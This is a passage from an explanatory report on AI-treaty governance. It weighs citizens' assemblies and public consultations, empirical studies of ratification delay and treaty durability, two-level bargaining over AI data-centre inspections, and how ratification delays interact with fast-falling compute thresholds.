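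The US Constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the 13 had approved it, so one reluctant state could not block it. An AI assembly could use the same rule to stop a single government from holding up a treaty. But if the United States or China stayed out, the treaty would not cover many of the models it was meant to control.

An August 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema* called for a global online consultation through AI platforms. People could answer in their own language, ask what a proposal meant and explain their views at length, which an ordinary survey does not allow. Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the next step, finding common ground. In a 2024 study by Google DeepMind, British participants preferred group statements written by an AI system to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time.

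A consultation can reach many people without representing the public. More than two billion people are offline, and those who choose to answer will differ from those who do not. Campaign groups supplied nearly all the replies to the Commission's consultation on TTIP. Fraud can distort the results much more. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A broadband industry campaign had produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million on the other side.

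A consultation on AI treaties would be an attractive target for manipulation, and AI can now write millions of comments that do not look alike. Organisers would need to check that each participant was a real person without creating a list of political opinions that a government could misuse. The platforms also belong to companies that a treaty would restrict. Even an honest company would have to choose how its system explained the case for limiting the company's products. Independent researchers would need to be able to inspect those explanations and the raw answers.

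Citizens' assemblies avoid some of these problems. Organisers choose a small group by lottery, adjust it to match the population in age, sex and other respects, and give members time to hear experts and debate. A campaign cannot add members to an assembly, but it can still try to influence the choice of experts or the wording of the question. People who accept an invitation may also be more interested in politics than those who decline.

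Citizens' assemblies need not take long. During its presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI. That spring, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 people and held an online assembly of about 450 on AI and online fraud. Legislators passed a law against fraudulent advertising within months. An assembly lasting three weekends would fit within the 90 days' notice that American trade law used to require before talks began.

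A global assembly is harder to make representative. One on climate change met online for 11 weeks in late 2021, with 100 members chosen by a lottery based on where people live. If seats in a similar assembly on AI were proportional to population, the United States would have about four of the hundred, and China and India about 17 or 18 each. This would represent people equally, but American senators would be unlikely to defer to the assembly. Chinese members might also hesitate to criticise their government's position. Separate national assemblies discussing the same questions would probably have more influence on the legislatures that must approve a treaty, at least in democracies.

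The results of past assemblies have depended heavily on what governments promised beforehand. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017. A parliamentary committee examined its report, and voters approved the constitutional change the next year by 66 percent to 34. British Columbia promised a referendum on whatever electoral system its assembly of 160 people proposed in 2004. The proposal won almost 58 percent of the vote but failed because the government had required 60 percent.

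A looser promise can leave participants dissatisfied, as it did in France. President Emmanuel Macron told a climate assembly of 150 people that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". The assembly produced 149 proposals, of which he immediately rejected three, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The global climate assembly had less reason to complain because governments had promised it nothing. It presented its declaration at the Glasgow climate summit, where negotiators had no duty to respond.

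An assembly's support does not guarantee the public's either. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care that followed from another assembly's work. The government had changed some of the wording, so the vote did not exactly test the members' recommendations. The result still suggests that showing "strong public buy-in" would require evidence from well beyond the assembly.

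Governments can also ratify a treaty after voters reject it. In a 2016 advisory referendum in the Netherlands, 61 percent of those voting rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine, on a turnout of 32 percent. The Dutch government obtained a declaration from other EU leaders about what the agreement did not promise, and ratified the unchanged text in 2017. The Netherlands abolished advisory referendums in 2018.

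No government is likely to let an assembly decide whether it joins an AI treaty. A government could more easily promise to hold an assembly before settling its negotiating mandate, and to publish a reply to each recommendation before asking legislators to vote. Congress could write both duties into a law like the Liccardo–Kiley bill. Officials could still reject the advice, but legislators would have the officials' written reasons before voting on the treaty.

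## Studies of many agreements: speed, bargaining strength and durability

Single cases can mislead because a treaty that a legislature blocks gets more attention than one it passes easily. Researchers have also studied hundreds or thousands of agreements at once, mostly on investment, trade and arms. These studies can test the general claims about legislative approval, but applying their results to AI requires some care.

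### How long approval takes

In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 countries signed between 1959 and 2007. In each treaty, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. The researchers scored each country's approval rules from zero, where no legislature had to approve a treaty, to three, where a supermajority had to. A country that needed majorities in two chambers scored two. Each treaty received the higher of its two parties' scores, on the assumption that the country with the harder rules would ratify last.

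They then used survival analysis to estimate how likely a treaty was to enter into force at each point after signature. The model predicts that almost all treaties will be in force within five years at a score of zero, but only about half at a score of two. Wider limits on a government's power, such as strong courts or regional governments, also slowed entry into force.

The actual record was better than the second prediction suggests. At least 70 percent of all the treaties were in force within five years, and about half within two. The predictions are therefore more useful for comparing approval rules than for forecasting how long a particular treaty will take.

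The study's main weakness is that its data show only when both countries had finished ratifying. France and Chad signed a treaty in 1960 that was still not in force in 2007, but the data do not show which government was responsible, or whether either legislature ever received the text. Some governments may not have been trying hard to ratify. Brazil signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s, partly because its leaders wanted to shift the debate at home in favour of foreign investment, and ratified none of them.

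Haftel and Thompson also found that, after allowing for other differences, democracies and countries with a good record of ratification finished somewhat faster. They think this is because negotiators in an open and predictable system can foresee problems and deal with them before signing. This supports consulting legislators early, but only indirectly, because the study did not measure consultation.

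*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) examines 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a treaty to the Senate, which then took another 2 years to consent, so nearly half the delay came before the Senate had the treaty. The United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352 treaties, and presidents never sent 32 of them to the Senate.

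The times for individual treaties vary widely around the averages. In 2003 the Senate consented to the enlargement of NATO about two months after the United States signed the protocols. Another treaty spent 41 years in the Senate, and presidents took 43 years to send a third one there.

Kelley and Pevehouse argue that many treaties stall because senators and presidents would rather spend their time on domestic laws. They found that presidents with more allies in Congress took longer to send treaties to the Senate. When the share of seats held by the president's party rose from 35 to 50 percent, the predicted median delay grew by nearly three years. Domestic legislation slows down in presidential election years, and the Senate approved about twice as many multilateral treaties in those years as in years without a national election.

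These are correlations, and something else about those years may explain part of them. But if the argument is right, a guaranteed vote would do more for many treaties than a lower voting threshold. A limit on debate, like the 20 hours that trade law allowed in each house, would also reduce the Senate time a treaty could take up.

A treaty can receive considerable attention from the Senate and still lack the votes for approval. After senators voted down a convention on disability rights in 2012, its supporters tried again. *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018* describes two hearings with 13 witnesses, testimony from the Secretary of State, and a draft resolution with 13 reservations, understandings and declarations to answer opponents' objections. The treaty had enough votes to pass the committee but not the full Senate.

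### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

In *Treaties' End* (2008), the law professor Oona Hathaway argues that congressional-executive agreements should replace almost all Article II treaties. She argues that they are more democratic because they include the House of Representatives, whereas senators representing about 8 percent of Americans can block a treaty. By her count, the Senate had voted down 21 treaties in its history, 12 of which had majority support.

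Hathaway also thinks that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable, because they are often easier to enforce in American courts and harder for a president to leave. Whether they are harder to leave is disputed. Research by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that about 70 percent of international agreements have a withdrawal clause. A president may be able to use such a clause regardless of how the agreement was approved.

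Others expect treaties to be more reliable, because a president who takes the trouble to win two-thirds of the Senate shows other governments that the commitment is serious. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) tested whether treaties last longer, using 7,966 agreements from the State Department's annual lists of treaties in force between 1982 and 2012. About 5 percent were Article II treaties and the rest were executive agreements.

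Treaties lasted considerably longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for subject, partner country, the president who signed them and that president's support in the Senate. A typical agreement had an estimated 14 percent chance of ending by the close of the period if it was a treaty, compared with 40 percent if it was an executive agreement. The typical agreement in this calculation was a defence agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency, so it resembles an AI treaty only loosely.

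The result does not refute Hathaway, because she wants both houses to vote on the finished text and says that an agreement Congress authorised in advance is no substitute for a treaty. Nearly all the executive agreements in Nyarko's data were either authorised in advance or rest on the president's authority alone. So few agreements have received a vote of both houses after negotiation that it would be hard to measure how long they last.

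An agreement's age is also a flawed measure of its reliability. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not account for how long governments meant each agreement to last. The United States and Taiwan, for example, cooperated on food aid for years through four short agreements made between the mid-1950s and 1967, changing the goods and amounts each time.

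Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which include the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects where conditions were hard to predict. The sample is small, and researchers had to judge how uncertain conditions were. Still, governments may simply use executive agreements for arrangements they expect to replace, which would explain much of Nyarko's result. Nyarko counters that a short term may itself be a sign that governments are unsure of each other.

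In *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019), Swaine points out that the State Department's lists do not record why an agreement ended. It may have ended because the United States broke its word, because the other country withdrew, or because the two agreed on something better. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades after everyone has stopped observing it.

### The selection problem

Even a perfect measure of reliability would not show why governments chose the treaty route. If they use it mainly for commitments they already mean to keep, treaties will last longer even if the Senate's vote has no effect.

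Suppose that 90 percent of firm commitments survive for 30 years and only 50 percent of tentative ones do, whichever route they take. Suppose also that governments make most of their firm commitments as treaties:

| | Firm | Tentative | Still in force after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 treaties | 80 | 20 | 82 |
| 100 executive agreements | 20 | 80 | 58 |

The gap is 24 percentage points, almost as large as the 26 points in Nyarko's estimate, although in this example Senate approval has no effect on how long agreements last. Sending all the tentative agreements to the Senate would not make them last longer.

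Nyarko's statistical controls address only part of this problem, because they account for an agreement's subject and partner but not for how much the two governments wanted it. Nyarko also ran a preliminary test of the idea that winning a difficult Senate vote signals commitment. If it does, treaties should outlast executive agreements by more when the president has little support in the Senate. In any given year, a treaty's risk of ending was about 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when support was low, and about 69 percent lower when it was high. The difference is in the predicted direction but, as Nyarko acknowledges, too small to settle much.

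Swaine adds that the president does not always choose the route. According to Swaine, the Senate itself insisted on approving SALT II, the 1979 nuclear treaty, which supporters of the signalling theory often cite as a case where a foreign government insisted on the Senate's approval. If senators demand treaties for the most important agreements, those agreements may last longer because they are important, and other governments would learn little from the president's choice of route.

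Treaties might also last longer because the Senate rejects the weak ones. People worried about bad AI agreements would count that as a success, but the surviving treaties would look durable partly because the others never took effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a rule change that moved similar agreements from one route to the other for reasons unrelated to their quality.

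### Two-level bargaining

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam introduced the theory of diplomacy as a two-level game. A government that faces harder approval at home can win better terms, because the other government has to offer more to get any deal.

Imagine that the United States is negotiating the number of visits its inspectors may make each year to another country's AI data centres. The president would accept as few as 2, and the other government would allow as many as 10. If the two sides split the difference within whatever range is acceptable, the result depends on Congress:

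| What Congress requires | Acceptable range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 2 to 10 visits | 6 visits |
| At least 8 visits | 8 to 10 visits | 9 visits |
| At least 12 visits | None | No deal |

In the second row, Congress wins three more visits without doing anything, as long as the other government believes Congress would reject a weaker deal. In the third row, Congress prevents an agreement that both governments wanted. The other country's legislature may have limits too. If it would reject more than 7 visits and Congress would reject fewer than 8, there is no deal, although the two leaders could have settled on 6.

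The risk is greater when nobody knows what Congress wants. Suppose the two governments sign a deal for 9 visits, but Congress might require 12. The president values 2 visits the same as no deal, so 9 visits are worth 7 to the president, compared with 4 for the deal that needed no approval. The president therefore gains from needing approval only if the chance of rejection is below three in seven, or about 43 percent.

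Early consultation can reduce this risk by showing the president whether an agreement is possible before talks begin. But if legislators would accept 4 visits, saying so in public would make it harder to hold out for 9. This is a reason to hold that part of the conversation in private rather than avoid it.

The evidence that this leverage works is weak. Kelley and Pevehouse warn that it can backfire if a country often fails to ratify. They quote a former State Department legal adviser who said that negotiating partners doubt the executive can get a controversial treaty through the Senate, and cite a claim that America's failure to ratify the Convention on Biological Diversity weakened its position in later talks on climate change and biosafety. The United States also has doubts about other countries. An American official told Haftel and Thompson that it hesitates to open investment talks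 with those that might not be able to ratify.

Interviews and examples of this kind show that negotiators worry about ratification, but not how often it improves their terms. To measure that, a researcher would need to know the least favorable terms each government would have accepted, and governments have strong reasons to hide this.

### Secrecy and posturing

Another political scientist, David Stasavage, argued in 2004 that open negotiations encourage posturing. Voters usually cannot tell whether a compromise was necessary, so a negotiator they are watching may take an extreme position to prove loyalty to them. In the inspection example, a president who had publicly demanded 9 visits would find it embarrassing to settle for 6, even if 6 were the best available. Closed talks make it easier to back down, but they also make it harder for voters to find out whether their negotiator gave away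 too much.

Stasavage and the economist Ellen Meade later studied the committee that sets American interest rates. After its members learned in 1993 that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings, they became less willing to voice disagreement, so publicity made them more cautious rather than more extreme. Central bankers trying to reach a joint decision are also quite different from diplomats representing rival governments.

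Stasavage's theory, like Jay's case for secrecy, gives little reason to hide a finished text, since negotiators have nothing left to posture about once the bargaining is over. Even during talks, publicity does not always change positions. In the Council of Europe's talks on AI, governments' main demands became public and hardly changed.

### Consultation and public acceptance

Some experiments support the claim, often made by defenders of consultation, that people will accept an agreement more readily if they had a say in it. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer reported in 2013 that people regarded international environmental negotiations as more legitimate when civil society groups took part. In Dür's experiment on the transatlantic trade talks, secrecy had a small effect in the same direction. Both studies measured opinions in a survey, and those opinions may not last through a real campaign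 for or against a treaty.

Neither experiment tested whether a legislative vote makes an agreement more acceptable, and neither was about AI. Researchers could fairly easily test this by describing the same AI agreement to randomly chosen groups, telling some that the legislature had approved it and others that the president had acted alone. They would also need to vary the terms, because people may care about the procedure only when they dislike the result.

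The evidence on AI itself is mostly descriptive. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) examined Brazil's AI bill, which a commission spent 240 days drafting with the help of meetings, seminars and public hearings. A Senate committee later added 85 amendments, and the bill passed with wide support in December 2024, more than two and a half years after the commission began. Ter-Minassian found it unclear whether public comments had changed the text. The legislators' support is also weak evidence of whether the consultation made the bill more acceptable to Brazilians.

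Public acceptance does not decide whether an agreement is ratified. Haftel and Thompson note that Canada ratified the North American Free Trade Agreement even though it was unpopular there, while Australia was slow to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change even though most Australians supported it. Kelley and Pevehouse quote a State Department official who explained that treaties "don't have a constituency". A consultation may matter more if it creates a constituency, as the campaigns over ACTA did for its opponents.

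### When the technology changes before the vote

Investment treaties are a convenient subject for research because they resemble each other and their purpose changes little over the years. AI agreements would be different on both counts. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the rate behind MIRI's proposed limits, the delays in these studies would have large effects:

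| Time from signature to approval | Example | Fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | NATO enlargement in the Senate, 2003 | 1.2-fold |
| 2 years | About half of investment treaties | 9-fold |
| 3.8 years | Average US multilateral treaty | 65-fold |
| 5 years | Slower investment treaties | 243-fold |

A limit on training that seemed strict when it was signed could therefore be far too loose after the average wait for a Senate vote. The delay matters much less for an agreement to share test results or answer a hotline, because it does not depend on a particular number.

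An AI treaty could easily take longer than these averages. Haftel and Thompson expect more resistance to agreements that require large changes, and Kelley and Pevehouse expect treaties that require new laws to wait longer for the Senate's consent. Strict limits on frontier AI would probably require both. But many treaties wait because few politicians care about them, and an agreement on dangerous AI might get the kind of attention that NATO enlargement did. It is hard to know which effect would be larger.

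Delay also makes the bargaining problem worse. In the inspection example, legislators who would have accepted 8 visits when the president signed might want 12 by the time they voted, because models had become more dangerous. Consulting them before signature would not prevent this if the vote came four years later, so a deadline for the vote would help more.

Koremenos's research suggests using fixed terms for AI agreements, since governments often choose them when conditions are hard to predict. In her example of the coffee trade, exporting countries agreed on quotas in 1962 and changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39 to 31 percent as other producers grew. Fixed terms would be much less useful for AI if every renewal took as long to approve as an average treaty. A five-year agreement that ran from the date of signature and took 3.8 years to approve would be in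 force for little more than a year.
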